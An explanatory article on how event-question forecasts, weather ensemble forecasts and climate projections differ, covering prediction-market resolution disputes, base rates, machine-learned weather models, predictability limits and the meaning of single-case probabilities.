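# Forecasting events, weather and climate: how the forecasts differ and how to score them

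## What separates an event question from a weather forecast and a climate projection?

A probability forecast gives the chance of an outcome as a number, such as 30 per cent. Weather services have issued these forecasts to the public for decades. Probability forecasts about politics, economics and science now come from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, and from platforms such as Metaculus, where forecasters enter a probability directly. Climate scientists also attach probabilities to the temperatures they expect later in the century under assumed emissions.

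A probability of 70 per cent can have a very different basis depending on whether it refers to rain in Albany, New York, tomorrow; two warring governments signing a ceasefire by 31 March; or the global temperature around 2050 if greenhouse gas emissions follow a stated path. The ceasefire is an event question, meaning a question about a future outcome with written criteria, a deadline and a source that will settle it. Resolving an event question means settling it by recording what happened. The temperature figure is a projection, a statement of what would follow if an assumed condition (here the emissions path) held.

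| | Rain in Albany tomorrow | Ceasefire signed by 31 March | Global temperature around 2050 on a stated emissions path |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the forecast covers | At least 0.01 inch of rain or melted snow at a given point in a stated period | An agreement that meets the written criteria before the deadline | A 20-year average, compared with 1850–1900, if emissions follow the path |
| Who or what produces it | A weather service, from computer models of the atmosphere | People, markets or AI systems, from news and judgment | Climate research groups, from dozens of climate models |
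| When the answer arrives | Within about a day | At the deadline, or days to weeks after it if there is a dispute | After 2060, and only if emissions have stayed close to the path |
| How often a comparable case recurs | Daily, at thousands of places | Rarely, and forecasters disagree about which past cases compare | Never in the same form |
| Who decides the answer | A rain gauge and the service that reads it | Platform staff or a vote, applying the criteria | The scientists who compile the temperature record |

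According to the National Weather Service's *What Does Probability of Precipitation Mean?*, a 20 per cent chance of rain is a 1-in-5 chance that at least 0.01 inch will fall at the reader's location during a stated period of 1 to 12 hours. It does not indicate how heavy the rain will be. Forecasts like this start from computer models. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, for example, runs one model built on the physics of the atmosphere and, since July 2025, another trained on past weather data. Each runs four times a day, up to 15 days ahead, as an ensemble of many slightly different runs. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, compared both models' wind-speed forecasts with measurements at 9,246 stations over 153 days, which gives up to about 1.4 million comparisons per model for each forecast range.

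The ceasefire forecast has no such basis. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, calls this sort of work judgmental forecasting, as opposed to time-series forecasting. It usually concerns a yes-or-no question whose answer will only be known later. On a prediction market the price serves as the probability, so a contract that pays 100 cents for a yes and trades at 70 cents implies a 70 per cent chance. Petrov (2026), in *Iran Ceasefire Odds Fall to 69.5%*, reported that on 17 November traders on the prediction market Polymarket put the chance of a 14-day pause in US strikes on Iran by 31 December at 69.5 per cent, down 11 points in 24 hours. That figure can be checked against only one outcome. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, note that this is true of event questions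 in general, so it takes many questions to tell a good 70 per cent forecast from a poor 60 per cent one.

The standard reference for global temperature is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Its *Summary for Policymakers* gives a best estimate of 2.0 °C above the 1850–1900 average for 2041–2060, with a "very likely" range of 1.6 to 2.5 °C. These figures assume an emissions path called SSP2-4.5, in which carbon dioxide emissions stay around current levels until the middle of the century. The best estimate is 1.6 °C on the lowest of the summary's five paths and 2.4 °C on the highest. The IPCC did not assess how likely each path is, and its glossary, *Annex I*, describes scenarios as "neither predictions nor forecasts". The probability attached to the 1.6 to 2.5 °C range therefore applies only if emissions follow SSP2-4.5.

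Climate scientists make predictions as well as projections. The IPCC's definitions, reprinted in the *Reference sheet of climate adaptation terms* from California's utilities regulator, the CPUC, describe a climate prediction as an estimate of how the climate will actually develop over a season, a year or a decade, starting from a particular state of the climate. *Climate projection*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, distinguishes a projection by its dependence on an emissions scenario, and so on assumptions about society and technology that may turn out false.

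### The parts of an event question

The headline "Will a ceasefire be signed by 31 March?" does not give enough detail to resolve the question fairly. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* require the writer to define every term that could affect the answer, cover borderline cases, and give the deadline a date and time zone. The source used to resolve the question should be an authoritative one that will still be publishing at that point, with a fallback in case it stops. The writer also sets a closing date, after which forecasters can no longer change their forecasts. Only Metaculus administrators may resolve the question.

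The guidelines recommend checking the result with the "clairvoyance test" of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for forecasting research. A person who could see the future should be able to give the question a definite answer. "Will Country X be at war with Country Y?" fails because states now often fight without declaring war and call the fighting something else.

The wording of a ceasefire question can change its answer. The contract in Accrue's *Russia x Ukraine ceasefire by April 30, 2026?* would resolve yes if the two countries publicly agreed to a general halt by that date, even if the halt began later. Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket, reproduces the rules of another contract, which requires the ceasefire to take effect by the deadline and then hold for at least 10 calendar days. Suppose both contracts had a deadline of 30 April, and the governments announced a ceasefire on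 29 April that was to start on 3 May but collapsed within a week. The contract on Accrue would resolve yes, while the Polymarket contract would resolve no.

The Polymarket rules also list precedents. The US–Iran ceasefire of 8 April 2026 qualifies despite isolated strikes and mutual accusations, because large-scale fighting did not resume. The Israel–Hamas pause of November 2023 does not qualify, because it lasted only about 7 days. The Sudanese ceasefires of May 2023 do not qualify either. Both sides agreed to them, but by most reports they never took hold.

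Even long rules can leave the meaning of a question's key word open to dispute. In spring 2026 Polymarket ran contracts on whether the United States and Iran would reach a "permanent peace deal", and traders had put more than $345 million through them by 15 June, according to Bloomberg's *Polymarket Traders Clash Over $345 Million Iran Peace Market* (2026). The two governments had just announced an agreement. The Next Web's *Polymarket’s $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* recounts that Pakistan's prime minister said it brought an "immediate and permanent" end to military operations, but the details that followed described a 60-day arrangement with further talks to come. Traders who had bet on yes pointed to public confirmation from both governments. The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026) reports that their opponents called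 the deal interim because it left the nuclear programme and sanctions to later negotiation.

Polymarket sends such disputes to the holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA, who vote in proportion to the tokens they have staked, and in this case they chose yes. Calcalist's *Was the Iran deal real?* quotes a trader who lost 100,000 shekels after expecting the two countries to sign something but judging that it could not be permanent while the nuclear issue remained open. The trader had a fair claim to be right on the facts, but the payout depended on correctly forecasting how the voters would read the contract, and people could keep trading on that during the vote.

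The source named in a question's rules can also lead it to resolve against what actually happened. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a question on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea did, but the question resolved no because the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never came. *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* describes a similar case, in which the US government granted student debt relief, but not through the law or executive order that the contract required, and traders who had read only the headline lost money. Two platforms can also treat the same event differently. Bloomberg's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026) reports that after the rapper Cardi B danced onstage at the 2026 Super Bowl, Polymarket ruled that this was a "performance",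 while its competitor Kalshi in effect gave refunds.

Some event questions never get an answer. Bosse and colleagues found that Metaculus has annulled about 8 per cent of its questions. When an expert checked 100 questions written by their automated system, 3 had to be annulled because the source had no data, in one case because a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection.

Weather services also need definitions, such as the 0.01-inch threshold for rain, but they can fix a definition once and apply it at every station for years without disputes over its meaning. A disputed word in a contract can change the outcome from no to yes, a much larger error than the one degree by which a poor thermometer might be off. Ceasefires also don't occur daily, so there are no new outcomes the next day to average out the mistake.

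### Where weather and event questions overlap

An event question can be about the weather as well as politics. Under the terms in Kalshi's *NHIGH*, a contract on New York's daily high pays according to the maximum temperature in Central Park on a given date, as reported in the National Weather Service's daily climate report. If the contract says "greater than 56 degrees", a high of exactly 56 does not meet the condition. The Weather Service warns that its figures are preliminary, but a correction made after the contract expires does not change the outcome. The choice of source also matters. Kalshi's *Weather markets* explains that daily temperature contracts settle on the Weather Service's report and hourly ones on readings from a private firm, The Weather Company.

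This Kalshi contract has the form of an event question, with criteria, a deadline and a source, but it is in substance a weather forecast. A trader can take the probability from the same models that a forecast office uses. Kalshi issues a new contract for each day, so several hundred comparable cases accumulate within a couple of years.

"Will this year be the warmest on record?" falls between these categories. The quantity is physical, and scientists understand both the long warming trend and how much single years vary around it, which the IPCC puts at about ±0.25 °C. But the question comes up only once a year, and the answer can depend on which temperature record it specifies. NASA ranked 2020 level with 2016 as the warmest year, while NOAA ranked it second. A single very hot year also doesn't establish that warming has crossed a level such as 1.5 °C, because the IPCC counts a level as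 crossed only when a 20-year average exceeds it.

### The properties that do divide the cases

Five properties sort forecasts better than their subject does.

- Known dynamics: physical equations describe how the atmosphere passes from one state to the next, and nothing comparable exists for a negotiation between governments.
- Repetition: rain forecasts face a new test every day under nearly the same conditions, whereas a particular war may produce a handful of serious ceasefire attempts.
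- Density of observations: thousands of stations report the state of the weather around the clock, while the facts that decide a ceasefire may be known to a few officials.
- Choice of questions by people: somebody picks which event questions to ask and when, but a weather model covers every day and place on its grid, dull ones included.
- Response to the forecast: tomorrow's rain falls regardless of what anyone predicted, while negotiators who read that a deal is 90 per cent likely may behave differently.

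A climate projection is based on the same physics as a weather forecast, but like the ceasefire, its outcome happens only once. The projection can also affect that outcome, since governments that dislike the projected temperature can change emissions. Forecasts can affect the outcomes of some event questions but not others, and Metaculus tries to avoid questions where publishing the forecast might do harm by causing or preventing the event.

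### Base rate, climatology and baseline

A forecast of a 40 per cent chance of rain tomorrow might be based on real knowledge of tomorrow's weather, or only on how often it rains in that month. Telling which requires a baseline, a simple forecast that takes little skill to make and that a better forecast should beat.

For weather the usual baseline is climatology, the long-run frequency or distribution of a weather quantity for a given place and season. The classical period for such statistics is 30 years, as the glossary in the IPCC's *Annex I* notes. If measurable rain or snow fell in Albany on 12 of the last 30 occurrences of tomorrow's date, climatology gives 40 per cent, whatever the sky looks like tonight. (A careful forecaster would count the neighbouring dates as well, to steady the figure.)

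Climatology is a special case of a base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred in a chosen group of similar past cases. The choice of group is nearly obvious for weather, but not for a ceasefire. One forecaster might count all wars of the past thirty years, another only earlier talks between the same two governments, and their starting numbers could differ widely. Two of the five precedents in the Polymarket rules qualify as ceasefires, but that fraction is not a reliable base rate, because Polymarket picked the precedents to illustrate the rules and the list leaves out all the months in which warring governments agreed on nothing. A cruder baseline ignores the subject of the question. About 30 per cent of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus resolve yes, according to Bosse and colleagues, so a forecaster who knew only that a question came from there could start at 30 per cent.

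Past frequencies are of little direct use for projecting the temperature of 2050, because the climate is projected to be warmer than any in the thermometer record. The simplest substitute is to extend the recent trend in a straight line. An earlier IPCC report did this and estimated that warming would reach 1.5 °C between 2030 and 2052.

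## Where does the probability come from?

Climatology gave Albany a 40 per cent chance of rain whatever the sky looked like that night. A weather service does better by estimating what the atmosphere is doing now and calculating what it will do next.

### From observations to a chance of rain

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) receives measurements from satellites, ground stations, balloons and aircraft. These measurements leave gaps and contain errors, so ECMWF merges them with its own latest short-range forecast into one estimate of temperature, wind, pressure and humidity over the globe. Meteorologists call this estimate the analysis. The analysis has grid points about 9 km apart, according to ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*.

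The analysis is never exactly right, and small errors in it grow. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz found this in the early 1960s in a three-variable model of atmospheric convection. As *Classical and Quantum Chaos from Foundations to Holography* (2026) recounts, extremely small changes to the starting numbers eventually led to drastically different outcomes. Lorenz used the image of a sea gull. The name "butterfly effect" came later, from the title that Philip Merilees, who convened a conference session, gave to Lorenz's talk.

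ECMWF therefore runs its model 51 times, once from the analysis and 50 times from altered versions of it. *Multivariate phase-space interpretation of ensemble forecasts* (Bonte and Vannitsem, 2026) describes the two parts of each alteration. The first comes from merging the observations repeatedly, with small variations each time, which indicates how uncertain the analysis is at each place. The second is a set of patterns that make forecasts diverge especially fast. ECMWF tunes the size of these patterns so that, on average, the runs differ from one another by about as much as the forecast is wrong.

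The raw probability is the share of runs in which the event happens. If 31 of the 51 runs bring at least 0.01 inch of rain to Albany tomorrow, the raw probability is 61 per cent. The method can also give useful warning of rare events. Slides from ECMWF (2013) show that, 9.5 days before Superstorm Sandy reached New Jersey, the centre's ensemble gave a 25 per cent chance of a severe wind storm in the north-eastern United States. Sandy did not form until two days after that forecast.

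Fifty altered runs are a small sample of the ways a forecast can go wrong. Bonte and Vannitsem examined 100 forecasts of one quantity, the height of a pressure level in the middle of the atmosphere. A global map of this height can vary in 129,600 independent ways, but the differences among 50 runs cover at most 49, and part of the actual error fell outside those.

Ensembles also make repeated mistakes, such as too much wind at a sheltered station or runs that resemble one another too closely. Forecasters correct these by comparing old forecasts with what the instruments then recorded. In one method that Kocsis and Baran used for wind speed, the corrected forecast is a bell curve cut off at zero, with

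centre = a + b² × (average of the runs)

variance = c² + d² × (variance of the runs).

A computer picks the values of a, b, c and d that would have given the best forecasts over a recent period. If the runs have forecast too much wind, the curve's centre moves down, and if they have been too alike, the curve widens. The same idea works for rain. If about 61 per cent of the runs are wet for tomorrow, but it rained on only 50 of the last 100 days with about that share of wet runs, the service should forecast a 50 per cent chance of rain.

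### Models that learn from past weather

Until recently, the model at the centre of this process was always a set of physical equations for the motion of air, heat and moisture. ECMWF's Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) is a neural network trained on records of past weather instead. In *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2025) describe how they trained the version that makes a single forecast. They gave it the state of the atmosphere at two moments six hours apart, had it predict the state six hours after the second, and adjusted the network to reduce its error. The training examples covered 1979 to 2022 and came from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. To forecast further ahead, the network uses its own output as the next input. A second stage of training prepared it for this by having it chain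 predictions together over periods of up to 72 hours.

This version went into operation on 25 February 2025 and can produce a ten-day forecast in about two and a half minutes on one graphics processor. The 51-member ensemble followed on 1 July 2025 and starts from the same altered analyses as the physics-based ensemble. ECMWF trained it with the CRPS, a score for whole distributions, so that its runs would spread realistically. Kocsis and Baran put its energy use at about a thousandth of the physics-based model's.

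A neural network can produce physically impossible output. An earlier version of AIFS sometimes predicted negative rainfall, so Moldovan and colleagues added a final layer that sets negative values to zero during both training and use, and the rain forecasts improved.

Whether learned models score better than physics-based ones depends on the data used to check the forecasts. Cheon (2026), in *Sonny-ENS*, built a small learned ensemble in 2.7 days of computing on one graphics processor. For 2022, it beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 96 per cent of 570 combinations of weather variable and forecast range. Cheon scored it on a coarse grid against ERA5, the reconstruction it was trained on. Kocsis and Baran scored forecasts against wind measured at stations and found that the uncorrected physics-based ensemble was substantially better than the learned AIFS at every range. Correction based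 on past forecasts removed much of the difference.

A third comparison suggests that the results diverge because learned models are strongest on large-scale patterns and lose much of that advantage at individual weather stations. Polichtchouk, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging*, steered the large-scale patterns in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble towards those in a learned one. The combination stayed skilful for up to two days longer in the tropics and about half a day longer elsewhere. Near the surface, the improvement reached 15 per cent when measured against ECMWF's own analysis, but was typically 1 to 3 per cent when measured at weather stations.

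A neural network can learn to forecast the weather from past records because it fits a general rule for how one state of the atmosphere leads to another. It can apply what it learned from a storm in one region to a similar storm elsewhere. The years 1979 to 2022 contain about 64,000 six-hour steps, each covering the whole planet, and air followed the same laws in all of them. That is enough repetition to make forecasts without writing the laws down. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an older estimate that learning from records would take 10³⁰ years of data. That estimate assumed a forecaster who searches the archive for a day almost identical to today and copies what happened next, and the whole atmosphere almost never repeats itself that closely. Someone forecasting a ceasefire still has to look for similar past cases, and has far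 fewer records to search.

### The two-week limit

Forecasters have long put the limit for predicting particular weather at about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the figure to work by Jule Charney and colleagues in 1966, in which errors in an early computer model doubled every five days. If errors always doubled at that rate, halving the error in the analysis would always add five days to the forecast, and better instruments could extend forecasts indefinitely.

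In a 1969 passage quoted in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (2026), Lorenz proposed that two nearly identical states of certain fluids become as different as two random ones within a finite time, and that making the initial difference smaller cannot lengthen that time. This is because errors grow faster at smaller scales. If the first halving of the error extended the forecast by five days, the second by two and a half, and so on, all the halvings together would never add more than ten days. Vonich and Hakim review later simulations that moved the limit only modestly, to about 15 to 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

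Vonich and Hakim then tested it with GraphCast, a learned model from Google DeepMind. They ran forecasts from 732 starting times in 2020, compared each with the weather that followed, and repeatedly adjusted the starting state to shrink the error. This reduced the error at ten days by 86 per cent on average. For 61 of the starting times, they tuned the state against 32 days of later weather, and these forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days by a common standard.

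They could do this only because they already knew the weather they were forecasting. The adjustments may have compensated for GraphCast's faults as well as errors in the analysis. To check, Vonich and Hakim gave the tuned states to Pangu-Weather, Huawei's learned model. Pangu-Weather's four-day error fell by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast, so a good part of the gain did not carry over. They still conclude that small-scale errors may affect large weather patterns only weakly, and that the atmosphere may be more predictable than Lorenz thought.

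Hassanzadeh and colleagues explain the behaviour of such models differently. Pangu-Weather comes in versions that step forward 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. With 24-hour steps, tiny changes to the starting state grew slowly and forecasts stayed useful for 9.3 days, but with 1-hour steps the changes grew fast, much as in a physics-based model, and forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days. They argue that coarse training data leave out small, fast processes, so the network learns the average effect of these processes on the large pattern without reproducing their rapid error growth. If so, a learned model can forecast well but be a poor guide to how quickly errors grow in the real atmosphere. Nobody has yet found a way to pick Vonich and Hakim's starting states in advance, so the limit still applies to forecasts issued today.

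Slow error growth also affects probabilities, because an ensemble whose runs stay too close together gives chances too near 0 or 100 per cent. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) compared four learned ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based one in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, using only one starting date, in June 2021. Over distances of thousands of kilometres, the spread grew realistically in all four. At around 400 km, NeuralGCM began with less than a tenth of the physics-based spread and did not catch up. The other three, including AIFS, already had about the full spread at that scale when the comparison began, so the comparison did not test whether they could grow it from a smaller error.

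### Why a projection can reach 2050

A temperature forecast for 2050 can make sense even though weather becomes unpredictable after a few weeks. In 1975 Lorenz distinguished two kinds of prediction. The first kind starts from the present state of the atmosphere and gives its state at a later time. The second kind describes how the statistics of the weather will change if something acting on the atmosphere changes, such as sunlight or the amount of carbon dioxide. For example, we can predict that July in Albany will be warmer than January, even though we can't predict whether it will rain there on 15 July next year, because the difference between the months depends on the height of the sun and not on today's weather.

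Weather forecasts and seasonal and ten-year climate predictions are of the first kind. Projections to 2050 are mainly of the second kind. Climate groups still run their models from several starting states, but they do it to average out natural ups and downs. A 20-year mean removes most of the variation that remains.

In climate projections, uncertainty about emissions and model structure takes the place of uncertainty about the starting state. The IPCC's best estimates of warming on its lowest and highest emissions paths differ by 0.8 °C for 2041–2060 and by 3 °C for 2081–2100 (1.4 versus 4.4 °C). Models differ in structure partly because clouds are too small for the grid of a typical climate model, so each group approximates them with its own formulas. As a result, the models produce different amounts of warming from the same amount of carbon dioxide. On the middle path alone, the IPCC's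 "very likely" range for 2041–2060 is 0.9 °C wide, slightly more than the gap between the lowest and highest paths.

The share of climate models that exceed some temperature is not a probability in the same way as the share of weather forecast runs that produce rain. Climate models are not a random sample, since research groups borrow code and ideas from each other, and there are too few past 30-year projections to correct the models as a weather service corrects its rain forecasts. The IPCC therefore also weighed observed warming and other evidence about the climate's sensitivity when it set its ranges. Learned models have an added difficulty because the records they learn from don't include the conditions of 2050. Hassanzadeh and colleagues note that simple learned models with some variables missing have failed to reproduce how a system responds to external forcing.

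### Building a probability for a ceasefire

Forecasters have neither equations to run nor 64,000 examples to learn from when they predict a war, so they estimate the probability by judgment. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Good Judgment Project did this. The team won the forecasting tournaments that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. The tournaments involved thousands of volunteers and more than 500 questions. The team trained forecasters to consider several groups of similar past cases before looking at the details of the current one.

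In an invented example, two forecasters are asked on 1 January whether two governments will sign a ceasefire by 31 March. One divides the wars of the past thirty years into three-month periods and finds that 16 of 200 ended in a signed ceasefire, or 8 per cent. The other looks at earlier talks between the same two governments, where 2 of 5 rounds succeeded, or 40 per cent. Both choices are defensible, but the first group mixes very different wars, and the second is so small that one more failed round would have lowered the figure to 33 per cent. Philosophers call the problem of choosing between such groups the reference class problem.

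| | Starting from all wars | Starting from these governments' talks |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 8% | 40% |
| Talks are already under way | 25% | 40% |
| One government faces an election in April | 14% | 25% |
| On 8 January the mediator announces an agreed text | 50% | 67% |

The first adjustment applies to only one forecaster. Talks were under way in 40 of the 200 periods, and 10 of those 40 ended in a ceasefire, which gives 25 per cent. The other forecaster had already counted only the periods with talks, so raising the figure again would use the same fact twice.

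The remaining steps are easier in odds, the chance of yes divided by the chance of no, so that 25 per cent is 1 to 3. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by how much more likely it is if a signing is coming than if it is not. Both forecasters think the election makes one government reluctant to sign, so they halve the odds. They think the announcement is six times as likely if a signing will follow as if it will not, so they multiply by six. After the first adjustment the second forecaster's odds are twice the first's, and they stay that way because both forecasters multiply by the same factors. News can push the percentages further apart, as the announcement does here, or closer together, but it does not show who chose the better group. The factors of one half and six are guesses, and there is no archive to show whether six should have been three.

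The forecast also has to change when nothing happens. Suppose the first forecaster says 50 per cent on 8 January, and the chance of a signing is the same on every day that remains. If the governments have still not signed by 1 March, the probability should have fallen to about 23 per cent. Mellers and colleagues report that, in the Good Judgment Project, how often people updated their forecasts predicted their accuracy better than any other behaviour measured.

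The last step is to pool forecasts from several people. The project's most successful method averaged the logarithms of the odds and then raised the resulting odds to a power. If a third forecaster at 80 per cent joins the two in the table, the odds are 1, 2 and 4. Averaging their logarithms gives odds of 2, or 67 per cent, and raising that to the power 1.5 gives odds of 2.8, or 74 per cent. The forecast moves further from 50 per cent because each person may know something the others don't, which gives the group better grounds for confidence than any member has. If all three have read the same news report and know nothing else, the power should be close to 1. The project estimated the power from data, much as a weather service estimates its corrections, and gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records. The method beat a simple average of forecasts in a control group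 by as much as 60 per cent.

A prediction market pools opinions through trading, so people who stake more money move the price further. Developers of AI forecasting systems often average several answers from the same model, but those answers can share a mistake that separately informed people would not all make.

### Seeing uncertainty as ignorance or as chance

The same evidence can lead people to 60 or to 80 per cent depending on what kind of uncertainty they think they face. Psychologists call uncertainty epistemic when it comes from ignorance and aleatory when it comes from chance. Whether two governments have already agreed in secret is an epistemic question, since some people know the answer, while whether a stray shell will wreck the talks looks more aleatory. *Judgment Extremity and Accuracy Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty* (Tannenbaum, Fox and Ülkümen, 2017) tested whether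 people give probabilities further from 50 per cent when they see an outcome as knowable.

In a pilot, 75 basketball fans answered questions about three upcoming games, and listing similar games made them more cautious. Some fans saw only the date of the game, while others saw it listed with two more games between the same teams. Fans who saw one date gave the Chicago Bulls an average chance of 72 per cent against the Detroit Pistons, and those who saw three dates gave 63 per cent for the same game.

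The first main study used 150 college basketball fans and 28 games in the 2015 national tournament. The fans saw each team's official ranking, gave their probabilities, and then rated some of the games on a seven-point scale from chance to knowable. Judgments were 3.7 percentage points further from 50 for each additional point towards knowable. In the quarter of ratings nearest the knowable end, 16 per cent of the answers were exactly 0 or 100, compared with almost none in the quarter nearest chance.

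A second study, with 205 people recruited online, covered twelve subjects from rainfall to the size of oceans. People may of course be more certain that the Atlantic is larger than the Indian Ocean simply because the evidence is better. Tannenbaum and colleagues therefore also asked how strong each side was, for instance how good each football team was, and fitted the formula

judged odds = (strength of one side ÷ strength of the other)ᵏ.

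A higher k means that the same difference in strength produces a more extreme probability. Across the twelve subjects, k was higher for those that people considered more knowable, with a correlation of 0.88.

The third study asked 199 people which of two US cities had been warmer, either on average over the previous year or on one arbitrary day. Judgments about the year were 4.8 points more extreme, and k was 2.17 for the year and 1.53 for the day. Part of this difference is justified, because a yearly average depends less on luck than a single day does. But the people whose sense of what was knowable changed most between the two tasks tended to show larger changes in k, although the correlation was only 0.24.

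The fourth study tried to change people's view of uncertainty directly. One hundred students predicted a series of Xs and Os. Half heard that the series had a pattern to find, and half that it was random. All then judged which of two cities would be hotter on 1 July. The pattern group's k was 1.44 and the random group's was 0.97. With these values, the formula gives a side twice as strong as its rival a probability of 73 per cent in the pattern group and 66 per cent in the random group. But the two groups' ratings of how knowable the temperature questions were did not differ reliably (4.39 against 4.27), so the exercise may have worked through something other than their view of uncertainty.

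More extreme judgments were not reliably better or worse overall. Tannenbaum and colleagues checked three of the studies with the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and what happened. People who saw outcomes as knowable were better at separating likely from unlikely events, but their percentages matched the actual frequencies less well, and the two effects roughly cancelled. Seeing the outcome as knowable tended to help on questions that most people got right and to hurt on those that most got wrong. Reasoning that some official must already know whether the ceasefire will be signed is therefore riskier the harder the question is.

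## What does a probability mean for an event that happens once?

The forecaster who put the ceasefire at 50 per cent on 8 January combined a base rate, one adjustment based on data and two guesses. A sceptic could reply that the 50 per cent is only an opinion written as a number, not a probability. The best-known version of this objection comes from the economist John Maynard Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*. In his sense of the word, roulette is not uncertain, life expectancy is slightly uncertain and the weather is moderately uncertain. But for the prospect of a European war or the price of copper in twenty years' time, he wrote, there is "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever".

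Keynes accepted that people have to decide anyway, and thought they do so by following conventions. They assume current prices sum up the future correctly until news arrives, and they rely on the judgment of everyone else, who may be better informed. He expected such conventions to break down suddenly, because so little supports them. If Keynes was right, the 69.5 per cent that traders on Polymarket, a prediction market, gave to a pause in US strikes on Iran measures agreement among traders and not the chance of a pause.

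The economist John Kay argues in *Spotting a banking crisis is not like predicting the weather* that probability language fits less well as mechanisms become harder to understand and events repeat less often. Probability theory began with games of chance, which are simple enough to repeat almost exactly. Kay thinks the idea can be stretched to cover weather forecasts, because forecasters keep adjusting their models against new data and the physics stays much the same. But bank failures are rare, and the economy that produces them may be changing constantly. Someone who is 90 per cent certain that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs is expressing what Kay calls a degree of confidence, not claiming that asteroids were to blame on 90 per cent of the occasions when dinosaurs died out. He thinks people often confuse this kind of confidence with a probability.

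These arguments make a serious case. A thousand tosses can show that 50 per cent is wrong for a particular coin, but whether or not the ceasefire is signed by 31 March, the result cannot show that 70 per cent was wrong, because that forecast allows for both outcomes. And if the number was not based on similar cases either, it is hard to say what a forecaster who says 70 per cent knows that one who says 60 per cent does not.

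### Frequency, propensity and degree of belief

Whether the objection succeeds depends partly on what a probability is. In *On Individual Risk*, the statistician Philip Dawid (2014) surveys the main accounts of probability and applies them to cases including a nightly rain forecast.

On the frequency reading, a probability is the share of trials in which an event happens if the trial is repeated indefinitely under identical conditions. Meteorologists usually explain rain forecasts in roughly this way, saying that a 30 per cent chance means it rains the next day in 3 out of 10 cases when conditions are like today's. In a street survey that Dawid cites, some people in New York and Berlin instead thought it meant that 3 out of 10 meteorologists expected rain, and a woman in Athens said that if we had 100 lives, it would rain in 30 of them tomorrow. Nobody can rerun a ceasefire negotiation under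 identical conditions, so a strict frequentist should decline to give a probability of a ceasefire.

The philosopher Karl Popper proposed that a probability is a propensity, a tendency in the situation itself. Arsenic has a tendency to kill even if nobody swallows it, and in the same way tonight's atmosphere might have a 70 per cent tendency to produce rain tomorrow. This reading applies readily to single events, in negotiations as well as in weather. But it is hard to find out how large the tendency is, and Dawid notes that there is little guidance on this except by going back to frequencies. The reading is also a poor fit when the outcome is already fixed but hidden. If the two governments have secretly agreed to sign on 20 March, the propensity may be close to 100 per cent, yet an outsider who says 70 per cent has made no obvious mistake.

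On the third reading, a probability is a person's degree of belief, which could be expressed as betting odds or as a price on a prediction market. This works equally well for rain, ceasefires and dinosaurs, and two people with different information can hold different probabilities without either being wrong. A probability on this reading is the same thing as what Kay calls a degree of confidence. Appleby (2004), in *Probabilities Are Single-Case, or Nothing*, urges physicists to adopt a view of this kind. He writes that most physicists have held that probability statements apply only to collections of cases, and he argues that such statements apply directly to individual events.

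Only the third reading gives the ceasefire figure a clear meaning, but half the objection remains. A person may believe anything, so we still need a reason for anyone else to take notice of the number.

Part of the answer is a theorem that the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti published in 1937. Suppose a forecaster thinks the order of results in a series of cases makes no difference, so that yes-yes-no is exactly as likely as no-yes-yes. De Finetti proved that this forecaster must also believe that the share of yeses will settle at some long-run value, and should use that value, once known, as the probability for each case. The cases can differ, as long as the forecaster knows nothing that would tell them apart. The forecaster who started from the two governments' five earlier rounds of talks could reasonably treat the next round as one more of the same until learning that one government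 faced an election in April. After that, the 40 per cent was only a starting point.

### Tomorrow's rain also happens only once

The two ceasefire forecasters disagreed about which past cases to count, which is the reference class problem. Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the problem affects versions of the other readings of probability as well as the frequency reading. An account of probability can avoid the problem by allowing almost any number, but then it is no use as a guide to what to expect or do. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* makes a similar point about medicine, that calling a patient's risk a degree of belief instead of a propensity does not help a doctor work out the risk.

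The same problem arises with rain. The climatological forecast for Albany was 40 per cent, based on 12 wet days in 30. A forecaster could count only the days with a west wind, then only those that also had falling pressure, then only those that also had a similar storm over the Great Lakes. Each condition leaves fewer days, but they are more like today. With enough conditions, only today is left, and its outcome is not yet known. Dawid describes the same problem for a man called Sam, whose risk of dying within a year depends on which of his characteristics an insurer counts. There is no reason to assume that the figure settles down as the insurer adds characteristics, and eventually no one else matches Sam.

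Forecasters who use computer models still have to choose a reference class. Kay points out that the share of model runs that produce rain equals the probability of rain only if the model describes the physical world correctly and the runs cover the full range of possible assumptions. Weather services correct that share using past days, and the set of days they choose is itself a reference class.

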